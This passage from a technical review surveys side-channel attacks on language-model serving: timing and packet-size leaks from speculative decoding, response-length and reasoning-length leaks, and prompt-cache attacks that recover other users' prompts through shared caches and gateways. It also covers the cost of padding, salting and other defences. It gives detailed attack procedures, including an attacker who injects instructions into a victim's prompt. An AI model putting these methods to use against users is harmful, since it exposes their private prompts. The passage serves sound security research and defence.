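The generated text doesn't reveal whether speculative decoding was used. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared about 9,200 tokens generated with speculation and a similar number without, and found no detectable difference in how often each token appeared. An operator can therefore switch speculation off without changing the text users get, so the leak is a side channel even under the classical definition. Speculative decoding borrows its idea from the speculative execution that Spectre exploits, but an attacker doesn't need traces of discarded work, because the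 number of accepted tokens is visible in the traffic.

### Timing over encrypted connections

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) defines the leak with the same kind of coin-flip game used for membership inference. The attacker sees only when each encrypted message of the response arrives, and has to guess whether the user's message has a certain property, such as being a request for medical advice.

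They first played this game on their own server with five open-source methods that produce several tokens at once, including speculative decoding. The user asked for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers. The attacker, who had recorded 100 queries in advance, could tell the two requests apart almost every time with each method. The researchers limited responses to 150 tokens so that length would not reveal which request the user had made. In a harder test, simulated users held conversations about either medicine or coding. After several turns, the attacker identified the topic in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the method.

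Commercial providers do not say exactly how they speed up their models, so Carlini and Nasr compared the time GPT-4 took on easy requests, such as counting to 100, and on hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. The preview versions that followed were about 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy requests. The attack also worked better on each new version.

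The attacker distinguished ordered from random numbers with 94.7% accuracy on GPT-3.5. Accuracy on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was at first only 60%, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which made the timing less precise. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the researchers could tell from a packet's size how many tokens it held. Correcting for this raised accuracy to 100%.

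These two requests are close to a best case for an attacker, since a small model can easily continue a list of consecutive numbers but can't predict random ones. In more realistic tests on the ChatGPT website, a classifier that used both timing and packet sizes separated medical from programming questions with about 80% accuracy after one message (guessing gives 50%). Given a story in one of ten languages, it identified the language 49% of the time.

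An attacker also has to keep the recordings up to date. Recordings of Claude's timing still worked after a month, but the attack on GPT-4 gradually got worse. The attack on GPT-3.5 suddenly became no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

### Attackers who control part of the prompt

An eavesdropper can't choose what the victim sends. Carlini and Nasr also considered an active attacker, who can add text to the victim's prompt and have it sent repeatedly but still sees only the timing of the responses. A company whose app sends users' private text to another firm's model might be in this position if the company writes the template around that text.

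In one test, the victim's prompt was one of 1,000 known questions. The attacker added 100 instructions to it in turn, such as "speak like a pirate when answering", and combined the evidence from all the responses. With each of the five methods, the attacker identified the question every time.

A second attack recovers a secret from a larger set of possibilities. The prompt contained a number between 1 and 1,000, and the attacker added a question about its first digit. Simple wording failed because the draft model and the main model usually gave the same answer. The attacker then had another language model rephrase the question repeatedly until only the main model could answer it: "When looking at that number, is X the initial digit? Yes or no?"

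The draft model always answers "no" to this question. If X is the wrong digit, the main model confirms the "no", and the following tokens can arrive with it. If X is right, the main model replaces "no" with "yes", and the software has to draft the rest again, which delays the second token. The original question, "Is the first digit in the number X?", produced a usable signal 56.2% of the time, and the final version did so 97.2% of the time.

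Nine questions can test every possible first digit. If each works 97.2% of the time, independently of the others, all nine work about 77% of the time, so errors build up over a long number. Carlini and Nasr suggest using the answers to narrow the number down to a few thousand candidates, then testing those with the first attack. They demonstrated both active attacks only on open-source systems.

### Recognising a prompt by its token counts

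Arrival times are noisy because they also depend on the network and server load. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) used packet sizes instead. A round that yields five tokens usually produces a larger packet than a round that yields one, regardless of traffic. A 2026 survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, therefore classifies this attack as traffic analysis and not purely as a timing attack.

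The victim in these experiments asks a medical chatbot one of 50 questions about diseases. The attacker knows the list, sends each question up to 30 times in advance, and trains a classifier on the resulting sequences of packet sizes. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The table gives the attack's accuracy on new responses at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens.

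| Method | Where the drafts come from | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Passages retrieved from a store of text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Token sequences saved during generation | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | Predictions from the main model's internal features | 77.6% | 24% |

At a low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so the pattern of accepted tokens repeats. A higher temperature varies the wording between responses, which also changes the pattern. Wei and colleagues attribute REST's much stronger leak to its datastore of earlier conversations, which makes more of its guesses correct and its pattern steadier.

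The methods also ran on different models, and only EAGLE ran on a remote server, more than 1,500 miles from the user. So the comparison doesn't show how much the method itself contributed to EAGLE's lower figure.

On that server, the researchers also tried a classifier based on arrival times, as in Carlini and Nasr's attack. At temperature 0.3, its accuracy was 14.4%, compared with 77.6% for packet sizes. With a simulated heavy load, the timing classifier's accuracy was 6.4%. Picking one of 50 similar medical questions is much harder than separating two requests chosen to differ, so these results are consistent with the near-perfect timing results above.

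The padding that hides token lengths does not close this channel. When Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same size, packet size still revealed how many tokens each packet contained. At temperature 0.3, the attack remained about 80% accurate for BiLD and 40% to 50% accurate for LADE.

### How much a closed list overstates the risk

Identifying one of 50 questions takes only log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information, which a long response can easily supply. Because real users phrase questions in their own way, Wei and colleagues trained the classifier on the original questions and tested it on reworded ones, such as "What leads to cardiogenic shock?" for "What causes Cardiogenic shock?" At temperature 0.8, accuracy fell from 100% to 40% for REST, from 66% to 14% for LADE and from 49% to 20% for BiLD.

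They also trained it on symptom questions about 50 common diseases, chosen without using the victim's list. They now counted the attack as successful if it named a disease whose symptoms overlapped with those of the right one, as judged by a language model. It succeeded 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. A successful attacker learns roughly what kind of illness the user asked about.

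All of these tests leave out users whose questions are not on the list. If 5% of a chatbot's users ask one of the 50 listed questions, a classifier that always names a question from the list will be wrong about the other 95%, even if it never errs on the listed ones. An attacker could train the classifier to reject unfamiliar traffic, but some false alarms would remain, and the experiments did not measure how many. The reported accuracies apply best to a service that answers a fixed set of questions, the case Wei and colleagues describe.

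A related paper by Soleimani and colleagues, *Wiretapping LLMs* (2025), also infers private attributes from the traffic of medical and financial applications.

### Extracting the text behind the drafts

REST leaks information to its own users as well as to eavesdroppers. It searches its datastore for the longest match with the text generated so far and proposes the tokens that follow the match. If the main model accepts them, they arrive as a group, and the user can tell that every token in the group is in the datastore, except possibly the last, which the main model adds.

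Wei and colleagues tested this on a datastore of 120,000 chatbot conversations. Asking the model for random paragraphs revealed 70,000 different sequences in three hours. Asking it to continue sequences that had already leaked revealed 200,000.

The attack confirms text in much the same way as the attack on memorisation filters, but it is less able to recover a random secret. A filter can block a private key that the model has never seen, but a drafted sequence is accepted only if the main model would have produced it anyway. Most of what leaks is therefore likely to be ordinary phrasing. Names or passwords could leak if the model is already likely to write them, for instance if the attacker's prompt contains the beginning of a distinctive document. An operator can avoid the problem by filling the datastore with public text only.

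### The length of the whole response

An eavesdropper can learn something even if the server generates one token at a time and sends the whole response at once. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) estimated the total number of output tokens from the response time and used that number as a side channel.

The first attack targeted translation. Tokenizers split some languages into more pieces than others, so the number of bytes per token helps identify the language. Suppose two translations are both 240 bytes long and each token takes 20 milliseconds. A translation that takes 1.2 seconds has about 60 tokens, or four bytes per token, while one that takes 2.4 seconds has about 120 tokens, or two bytes per token. The attacker also compares the length of the output with that of the input.

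With exact token counts, the attack on the translation model Tower identified which of ten languages was in use 48% of the time from one request and 82.5% of the time from 50 requests by the same user. It always identified Chinese, Russian and Korean, but it confused related languages such as Spanish and Italian. Response times worked as well as exact counts when the model ran on a rented server that handled one request at a time.

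The second target was classification, where a model chooses between two labels and explains its choice. If the model tends to write longer explanations for one label, an observer can use the response time to guess which label it chose. On 12 tasks with Google's Gemma 2, these guesses were 63% to 67% accurate, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy was about 15 points higher when the examples in the prompt had longer explanations for the label that already tended to get them.

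The correlation between response time and length was only 0.37 for GPT-4o, compared with at least 0.987 for models on the researchers' own machine. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie suspect that speculative decoding was one reason, since it makes the time depend on the number of rounds as well as the number of tokens. They still identified the label 74.7% of the time by sending their own requests every minute to measure the current speed.

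A response's length can also reveal that a model refused to answer, because refusals are usually short. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program that runs on the same server as the model and detects refusals without seeing network traffic. The program measures how long generation lasts by observing how generation affects the memory that the graphics processors share. The method fails on models that respond to forbidden requests at full length.

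A response's length may depend on a secret that the response never mentions. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told six commercial models to keep a one-digit number secret and then gave them ordinary requests from real users. They removed all digits from the responses, and a decoder based on response length then recovered the number in 51% of tests for Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% for GPT-5.4, compared with 10% for guessing. Their attacker could read the responses, whereas someone watching encrypted traffic would measure length less exactly and would usually not know the prompt.

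### Reasoning length and early exit

Reasoning models generate a hidden chain of thought before the visible answer, and harder problems tend to need a longer one. Providers often tell the customer how many hidden tokens the model generated. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *EchoCoT* that this count gives outsiders useful information about the hidden text. An eavesdropper doesn't receive the count but could estimate it from the pause before the answer starts.

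The length of the reasoning might also reveal information about training data. *When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model uses more words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" when it works on text it did not see in training. But counting those words requires access to the reasoning, and a pause can have many other causes, such as a busy server.

Early exit saves work by using a multi-exit network, which has output stages at different depths and stops at the first one whose confidence in its prediction exceeds a threshold. An easy input might use four layers and a hard one twelve, so the running time reveals which exit the network took. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified the exit from running time with more than 99% accuracy in experiments on image classifiers. They cite earlier work in which an observer used exits and timing to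 infer the label that a network had given an image.

Tian and colleagues let the attacker, a cloud provider, design the network. The provider trains it so that photos with a chosen property, such as showing a person of a certain ethnicity, tend to leave at one exit. The provider cannot see the photos, but it can infer the exit from how long each request takes. Across ten properties, 79% of the photos that the attack flagged had the property, and the attack flagged 71% of the photos that had it. The network's accuracy at its official task fell by less than 1.3%. By Lampson's distinction, this is a covert channel because the attacker built the network to send the signal.

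Making both paths equally long would stop an observer who can only measure time, but *GATEBLEED* (2025) shows that it may not stop a program on the same processor. Modern processors switch off idle circuits, including those that multiply matrices, to save power, and the circuits take time to wake up. The attack uses this delay to find out whether a network exited early, even when the two paths take essentially the same time. The paper also uses the attack to test whether an input was in the training data of a 24-layer transformer that could stop after layer 12, since models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on.

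Language models can apply the same idea to each token by skipping some layers for tokens that seem to need less computation, a design called mixture of depths. Carlini and Nasr expect this design to leak information through timing, as speculative decoding does, but they had no public implementation to test.

### What it costs to hide the work

Wei and colleagues measured padding and grouping against the attack with a known list of 50 questions, at temperature 0.8.

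| Defence | REST | LADE | BiLD | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% | 49% | None |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | 27% | 4% | 5% | 5 to 8 times as many bytes of text |
| Padding every message to 1,024 bytes | 2% | 3% | 2% | 230 times as many bytes of text |
| Grouping 20 rounds, best results | 52% | 9% | 11% | Text appears later and in larger pieces |

The figure of 230 exaggerates the effect on a real connection because it is based only on the text, about 4.5 bytes per message, and excludes the envelope. With the 91-byte envelope in Cloudflare's example, full padding would make each message about 12 times as large, and random padding would add about a quarter. Since text takes up so little bandwidth, many operators could accept even the larger increase.

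Grouping 20 rounds of 30 milliseconds each instead delays the text by up to 570 milliseconds. The response still finishes at about the same time, so the operator keeps the full benefit of speculation and the user only sees somewhat less smooth streaming. However, an attack on REST is still right half the time with this grouping.

Neither measure hides the timing of the messages. Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at fixed intervals, or an empty message when no token is ready. Using response times from GPT-4o, they estimated that an interval of 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase traffic by 50% to 300%. An interval of 80 milliseconds would increase traffic by less than 10% but delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds.

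The right interval depends on how fast the model is. An interval of 80 milliseconds allows at most 12.5 tokens a second. If speculation lets a server produce 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer would take 24 seconds to deliver instead of 6, and the speed gained from speculation would be lost. The operator could then just as well turn speculation off, which would remove the pattern of accepted tokens. Wei and colleagues report that speculation usually makes decoding two to five times as fast.

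Hiding the total length requires further padding. For translation, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimated that delaying every response to match the language with the most tokens would make Tower 93% slower on average, because Korean needs about twice as many tokens as the other languages. For two models with more balanced tokenizers, the slowdown was about 13%. Asking the model for a fixed length adds less delay but is unreliable. An instruction to write a 60-word explanation reduced the accuracy of the classification attack on GPT-4o from 88% to 62%, but left it at about 80% on Gemma 2.

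## Prompt caches shared between users

With a prompt cache, the delay before a response starts depends on what people sent to the server earlier. If several customers share the cache, an attacker with an ordinary account can learn about another customer's prompt by measuring this delay, without watching that customer's network traffic or running a program on the server.

### Reusing the beginning of a prompt

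A token's keys and values do not depend on later tokens, so two prompts that begin with the same 2,000 tokens have the same keys and values for those tokens. The server can store them after the first request and load them for the second, so prefill only processes the rest of the second prompt.

The match has to start at the first token. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two requests that both begin "Help me translate this sentence into". The second can reuse the work done for the first, but a request that begins "Translate this sentence" can't reuse any of it.

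Many prompts begin with the same long text as an earlier prompt. A chatbot sends the whole conversation again with every new message, and an app puts the same instructions before every user's question. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can reduce the time to first token by up to 80%. OpenAI also charges up to 95% less for reused tokens.

Serving software stores the keys and values in blocks. vLLM, a widely used serving program, puts 16 tokens in each block. It labels each block with a code computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's label, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. OpenAI's service reuses nothing in prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens and counts matches in steps of 128. In an example response from OpenAI's launch announcement, 1,920 (15 × 128) of the 2,006 prompt tokens came from the cache.

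### Guessing a prompt block by block

Suppose a cache uses blocks of four tokens, every word is one token, and a victim has sent "Please write a letter to Dr Novak about my epilepsy and driving". The attacker knows the first four words and tries possible continuations.

| Attacker's prompt | Blocks the server can skip |
|---|---|
| Please write a letter to Dr Patel about | 1 |
| Please write a letter to Dr Novak about | 2 |
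| Please write a letter to Dr Novak about my asthma and driving | 2 |
| Please write a letter to Dr Novak about my epilepsy and driving | 3 |

The prompt with "Novak" gets a faster response than the one with "Patel", so the attacker keeps it and moves on to the next block. With 50 plausible doctors and 200 plausible illnesses, guessing one block at a time takes at most 50 + 200 = 250 tests, while guessing both at once could take 50 × 200 = 10,000.

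Every token in a block has to be right, so larger blocks make guessing harder. The attacker also gets only one clean test of each guess, because the test itself puts the guess in the cache.

In practice, skipping four tokens saves far too little time to notice. On the graphics processor that Sun and Xiao used most, skipping 1,024 tokens of prefill saved 68 milliseconds and skipping 4,096 saved about 300. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the time gap between a cache hit and a miss grew with the length of the match and the size of the model, and was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. The gap was smaller on a faster graphics processor, and it disappeared as the server got busier because time spent waiting in the queue outweighed the time saved.

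Pennas and colleagues also estimated how often prompts contain something worth guessing. In three collections of conversations, an automated tool found personal information in 19% to 27% of prompts. When they hid these details, a small language model guessed between 23% and 53% of them correctly. The highest figure comes from UltraChat, which Wu and colleagues describe as dialogue between two chatbots, so it is weak evidence about real people's prompts.

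### An audit of 17 commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. Their prompts were 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which common tokenizers turn into 5,000 tokens. Nobody else would have sent the same sequence, so any cache match had to come from the experiment.

The researchers tried to produce a cache hit by sending a random prompt from a "victim" account 1, 5 or 25 times. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending. To produce a miss, the researchers sent a new random prompt. They asked for only one token of output, so the total response time was the time to first token.

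They collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Write F_hit(t) for the share of attempted hits that had a response within t seconds, and F_miss(t) for the same share of misses. The test uses the largest gap between them:

D = max over t of (F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)).

If the service has no cache, both sets of times come from the same distribution, and the gap D between them is usually small. With 250 times in each set, the probability of a gap of at least D is then roughly exp(−250·D²). Gu and colleagues required a probability below 10⁻⁸, which means a gap of about 0.27, or slightly more after their correction for running several tests. For example, the result would meet this threshold if 60% of attempted hits but only 30% of misses took less than 300 milliseconds.

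The researchers first tested one account, then two accounts in the same organisation, and then accounts in different organisations. Where a provider had no organisations or the researchers could not test them, they went straight to two unrelated accounts.

| Sharing detected | Services |
|---|---|
| Between unrelated customers | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate, and the embedding models of OpenAI and Microsoft Azure |
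| Within one organisation only | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together, and GPT-4o mini on Azure |

A service can have a cache even if a timing test doesn't detect one. DeepSeek's response times showed no difference between cache hits and misses, but its responses included counts of cached tokens. Those counts confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

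Detecting caching from hundreds of measurements is also easier than telling from a single measurement whether one prompt was cached. For the services that shared caches between unrelated customers, the area under the precision-recall curve for single requests was between 0.71 and 0.90 when the researchers timed the requests on their own computer. Accuracy fell towards chance as the matching text got shorter. On the OpenAI and Azure embedding services, the victim had to send the prompt 25 times before the test detected sharing. Gu and colleagues suggest that these services spread requests over several servers with separate caches.

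The researchers told the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting their caching policies. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out.

Gu and colleagues could not extract a whole prompt token by token, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token and a single wrong guess would have ruined every later one. In an earlier draft of the paper, *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, they added that OpenAI's caching in steps of 128 tokens makes such attacks "all but impossible". They expected attacks to be easier on prompts that fill personal details into a known template.

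### What caching revealed about an embedding model

The audit also detected reuse of cached prefixes in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that converts a text into a list of numbers. This suggests that the model is decoder-only, though OpenAI had not published its architecture. In a decoder-only model, as in a chatbot, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the server can reuse the keys and values of a prefix that two texts share. In an encoder, the other main type of embedding model, each token attends to the whole text, so changing the last word alters the keys and values of the first words too, and the server cannot reuse them.

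Prompts with the same beginning but different endings produced cache hits on OpenAI's service. The model returned different numbers for different endings, so the service was not just sending back a stored answer. Gu and colleagues concluded that the model is decoder-only, assuming it is a transformer, the standard design for language models.

An attacker can run this test from a single account by sending both prompts. Giving each customer a separate cache therefore protects other people's prompts but doesn't hide this fact about the architecture.

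### Reading the order of responses

Wu and colleagues found a way to detect a cache hit without measuring delay. Their attack, PromptPeek, exploits a scheduling rule called longest prefix match, which SGLang, another serving program, used by default. The rule moves the waiting requests with the longest match in the cache to the front of the queue. This makes good use of the cache, but it also makes the order of the attacker's responses depend on what the victim sent.

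In their example, the victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert", and the attacker already knows "Imagine you are". The attack finds the next token in four steps:

1. A language model on the attacker's computer suggests likely next tokens, such as "a", "an" and "the". It also picks a very unlikely one, "%", for use in dummy requests.
2. The attacker sends many copies of "Imagine you are %", then one request for each candidate, then many more copies of the dummy. Each request asks for only one token of output.
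3. The first dummies occupy the server, so the other requests have to wait. Processing these dummies also puts "Imagine you are %" in the cache.
4. The server sorts the waiting requests. The dummies and "Imagine you are an" each match four cached tokens, while the wrong candidates match only three.

The response to "an" therefore arrives between the two groups of dummies, and the responses to "a" and "the" arrive after both. If none of the candidates is right, all of their responses arrive last. A difference of one token is enough to change the order, even though it would hardly change the response time.

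The attacker also needs to know whether the victim's prompt is still in the cache. The server deletes the least recently used text first, so the attacker checks whether one of their own earlier wrong guesses is still there. If that guess is gone, the victim's older prompt is probably gone too.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with simulated users. They report a success rate of 95% when the attacker had no prior knowledge of the prompt and 99% when the attacker knew its template. The 99% includes prompts that were only partly recovered. With a known template, the attacker needed only 60 requests to find a person's gender, age, weight and height.

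The test conditions helped the attacker. The server ran at most 16 requests at once, which made it easy to fill, and the attacker generated guesses with the same model as the victim's service. Even so, some tokens took thousands of guesses. The attack also depends on the scheduling rule, and by 2026, SGLang and the other main serving programs that Sun and Xiao examined processed waiting requests in order of arrival by default.

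### Why every request behind a hit finishes sooner

Serving in order of arrival creates a different signal. If the person at the front of a queue takes one minute less than expected, the ten people behind them are each served a minute earlier. The cashier saves one minute, but the total waiting time falls by ten minutes. Sun and Xiao call this a copied saving because everyone waiting gets the full minute.

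A cache hit on a language model server also lets later requests finish sooner. The server works through waiting requests in steps, with a limit on the number of tokens per step, and starts each step as soon as the last one ends. When a hit lets it skip part of one prompt, it reaches all the later requests sooner, until it runs out of work. In a test on an otherwise idle server, the researchers queued 16 requests behind one with a 1,024-token hit, and each of the 16 finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier than without the hit.

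An attacker can therefore send a probe, which is a request containing the suspected text, and time other requests sent just after it. These other requests, which Sun and Xiao call listeners, contain unrelated text and ask for one token of output.

With the right request lengths, even a 16-token cache hit makes the difference between a large delay and none. Suppose each step can process 2,048 tokens. The probe contains the 16-token text followed by 48 new tokens, the first listener has 2,000 tokens, and the second has 2,048. A longer request sent first keeps the server busy while these three join the queue.

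| Step after the longer request | Work if the text is cached | Work if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 from the probe, 2,000 from listener 1 | 64 from the probe, 1,984 from listener 1 |
| 2 | 2,048 from listener 2 | 16 from listener 1, 2,032 from listener 2 |
| 3 | None | 16 from listener 2 |

The server sends a listener's response at the end of the step in which it finishes processing that listener's prompt. If the text is in the cache, the server finishes listener 1's prompt in step 1. Otherwise, the prompt's last 16 tokens do not fit in that step, and the response has to wait until the end of step 2. Processing 16 tokens takes only about a millisecond, but a full step takes about 156 milliseconds.

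In the experiment with eight listeners, a 16-token cache hit made the first seven finish 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier. The eighth finished only about 30 milliseconds earlier, because its leftover tokens were processed in a short, separate step. Telling hits from misses by the probe's own time to first token gave an advantage of 0.07, barely better than guessing, while using the listeners' times gave 0.987. A service could therefore delay the probe's response to make a hit look like a miss and still reveal the hit through the listeners' times.

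### The attack on a busy server

Other customers' requests also take up room in each step, so the attacker can't rely on a fixed delay. Sun and Xiao send one group of listeners before the probe and another after it. Listeners that finish in the same step get their responses at almost the same time, so the attacker can see where each step ended. The attacker uses the first group to measure how many of its tokens fit into a step, and the second to check whether the probe needed as much room as it would without a cache hit.

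The attacker has to send these requests quickly, before another user's request arrives between them. If other requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, the probability that none arrives within w seconds is e^(−λw). In one part of the test, with the server at half its capacity, about 2.27 other requests arrived per second, so a 98-millisecond window would stay clear with probability e^(−2.27 × 0.098), or about 80%. An interruption does not always spoil the reading, because only requests of certain lengths are easy to confuse with a miss.

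Sun and Xiao replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure service on one server. Their first version of the attack sent too few requests after the probe and often misread 256-token texts. They fixed this and ran the corrected version twice with the same settings. In both runs, a single probe gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, with the server at up to half its capacity. Testing for a 256-token text took 176 requests, and testing for a 4,096-token text took 20.

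Timing only the probe was nearly useless for 1,024-token texts at a quarter and half of capacity, with an advantage of at most 0.19. Pennas and colleagues also found that load hides the difference in a request's own response time. But their conclusion that heavy traffic eliminates the leak does not hold for an attacker who also times other requests.

These runs produced the false-positive rate of 1 in 782 discussed earlier. If one text in 1,000 is cached, only about 44% of positive answers are right at that rate. When the researchers put a common type of relay server in front of the model, the false-positive rate rose to between 2.5% and 2.9%, so fewer than 4% of positive answers would be right.

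The attack is more useful for choosing from a short list. Sun and Xiao tested it on a system that looks up relevant passages in a collection of articles and adds them to the user's question. The attacker had four candidate passages and knew when the victim asked a question. At half capacity, the attacker correctly identified the retrieved passage 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The passage can reveal the subject of the victim's private question.

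### Where the queued-request attack fails

The attack works only if the victim's text stays in the cache until the attacker tests for it. At 75% of capacity, the attacker's advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. It was lowest when the memory was nearly full, because the server had already deleted the text in more than a quarter of the trials. The attacker's own requests can also push out the victim's text. With a 70-billion-parameter model at half of capacity, this happened in 37% to 54% of trials, and the advantage fell to about 0.45.

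Large services run many copies of a model, often with separate caches. If the service sends each request to the copy whose cache has the longest match, the probe reaches the copy that holds the text. With four copies, this routing gave an advantage of at least 0.90 for 4,096-token texts and 0.60 to 0.71 for 1,024-token texts. When the service assigned requests in rotation, a single probe for a 1,024-token text had an advantage of at most 0.11, but honest users would miss the cache as often as the probe does.

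Short texts are hard to detect on a busy server. Sun and Xiao's proof covers cache hits of about 144 tokens or more, given the request lengths they used and a step that holds 2,048 tokens. On a GPU where a step held 8,192 tokens, the advantage in detecting a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45. They could detect a single 16-token block only on an idle server.

The attack also tests only for membership, so the attacker must already have the text they want to check. Sun and Xiao did not try to reconstruct an unknown prompt, and they tested the attack on their own servers, not on a commercial service.

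### Who shares a cache now

A cross-customer attack needs a cache shared between customers, and the largest services now share caches only within an organisation or part of one. OpenAI shares them within an organisation, according to its *Prompt Caching 101*. On its own service, Anthropic separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, but it separates them by organisation when customers use its models through Amazon or Google. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between separate accounts that connected to them directly.

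People within an organisation can still test each other's prompts. Gu and colleagues mention a chief executive who handles business data that other employees should not see. They suggest that a company could create separate organisations for groups of employees who should not share information.

A colleague probing the shared cache also has more time than before. When OpenAI launched prompt caching in 2024, it said it always removed cached text within an hour of its last use, but it now offers to keep the text for up to 24 hours. Microsoft makes 24 hours the default for OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.4 and offers no shorter setting.

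### Many customers behind one account

Many people buy access to language models through a reseller or gateway, which offers models from several companies under one account. OpenRouter is one of the largest. The gateway identifies each customer separately, but it may forward all their requests under its own account with the model provider. The provider then treats these customers as one organisation, so they share a cache.

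Fahey found that customers using OpenRouter shared prompt caches at all three providers that had kept direct customers separate. On Groq, every response that gave a cached-token count showed a match with the other account's prompt. Fireworks gave no such counts in this test, but Fahey detected the sharing from response times. On OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests matched the other account's text. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own keys for the provider. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey gave it access.

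*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source gateways, the software that many resellers run, with two customers, Alice and Bob, behind one provider account. Alice sent a long random prompt, Bob sent the same prompt, Alice repeated it, and Bob sent an unrelated one. With OpenAI as the provider, all five gateways reported 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 cached tokens for these requests, in that order. The count for Bob's first prompt shows that somebody had already sent it, and the 0 for his unrelated prompt shows that the cache did not match every prompt. All five gateways also shared caches between customers when Anthropic was the provider.

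The attacker in this test reads an exact number instead of measuring time. The provider reports this number so that customers can check their bills, but it reveals another customer's prompt because the gateway has merged their accounts.

None of the five gateways gave each customer a separate provider account by default. Three of them chose an account separately for each request, so adding accounts would spread each customer's text over more caches, and customers would still share those caches.

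Sun and colleagues also tested OpenRouter's most-used models from companies that do not publish their weights. For 12 of the 28 models, one account could detect another's prompt on at least one route, and these 12 received about a third of the traffic to such models. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, 11 gave unclear results and 4 were not tested. They used a single pair of accounts, so the figures do not measure what share of requests an attacker could detect.

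The 1,024-token minimum offers little protection for coding agents. Sun and colleagues examined 17 sets of public instructions that agents such as Claude Code and Cursor send before the user's request, and every set was longer than 1,024 tokens. An attacker can copy these instructions and add a guess at the private text that follows.

On one commercial gateway, the researchers recovered text they had not known in advance. The victim, a second account they controlled, had sent a long known passage followed by eight secret words, each from a list of four. The service counted cached tokens individually, so a correct guess raised the count by one compared with the wrong guesses. The researchers ran the same guesses after an opening the victim had never sent, and later repeated the experiment without the victim, to rule out cache hits on their own earlier guesses. They recovered all eight words,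 one of 4^8 = 65,536 possible sequences, with 258 requests including the checks.

That vocabulary is very small, and with 2,048 possible words at each position, the same procedure would take about 98,000 requests. The researchers had to stop two attempts with eight candidates per position because a wrong guess unexpectedly missed the cache altogether, which left nothing to compare.

Counting in steps of 128 tokens hides most single-token gains. But if the known text ends one token before the next step, a correct guess completes the step and raises the count by 128. Similarly, if a template has a one-word blank 60 tokens before the next step and the attacker knows the 59 tokens after it, only the right word extends the match to that step.

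A match shows that some customer of the gateway sent the text, but not which one. That may be enough to identify the sender if the gateway has only five customers, but it may reveal little if there are thousands.

Gateways can't always give every customer a separate cache by opening more provider accounts. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, and OpenAI creates additional organisations only on request. A gateway with 1,000 customers and 100 separate caches must put at least ten customers in one of them, unless it can separate customers within a single account.

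## What it costs to hide shared cache hits

A gateway could keep its customers' cached text separate within a single provider account if the provider accepted a private value, called a salt, with each request. vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation describes such an option, which mixes the salt into the label of a prompt's first cache block. Every later label depends on the one before it, so customers with different salts never share cached blocks, even if they send the same text. Each customer can still reuse cached blocks from their own earlier prompts.

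Several research groups have tried to keep some of the speed-up that sharing provides while hiding it from attackers. Sun and Xiao describe these defences using three settings: what text customers may share, when the server releases a response, and how the provider reacts if it suspects probing.

| Defence | What customers may share | When responses leave | Reaction to suspected probing |
|---|---|---|---|
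| Salting | Nothing | When ready | None |
| SafeKV | Text that a detector considers harmless | When ready | Stops sharing that text |
| CacheSolidarity | Text that no second customer has reused yet | When ready | Blocks reuse beyond a flagged point |
| KVGov | Nothing, or only a common template | When ready, or after a random delay | Audits customers |
| Mirage | Everything | Some responses leave late | Starts the delays |

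### Separate caches

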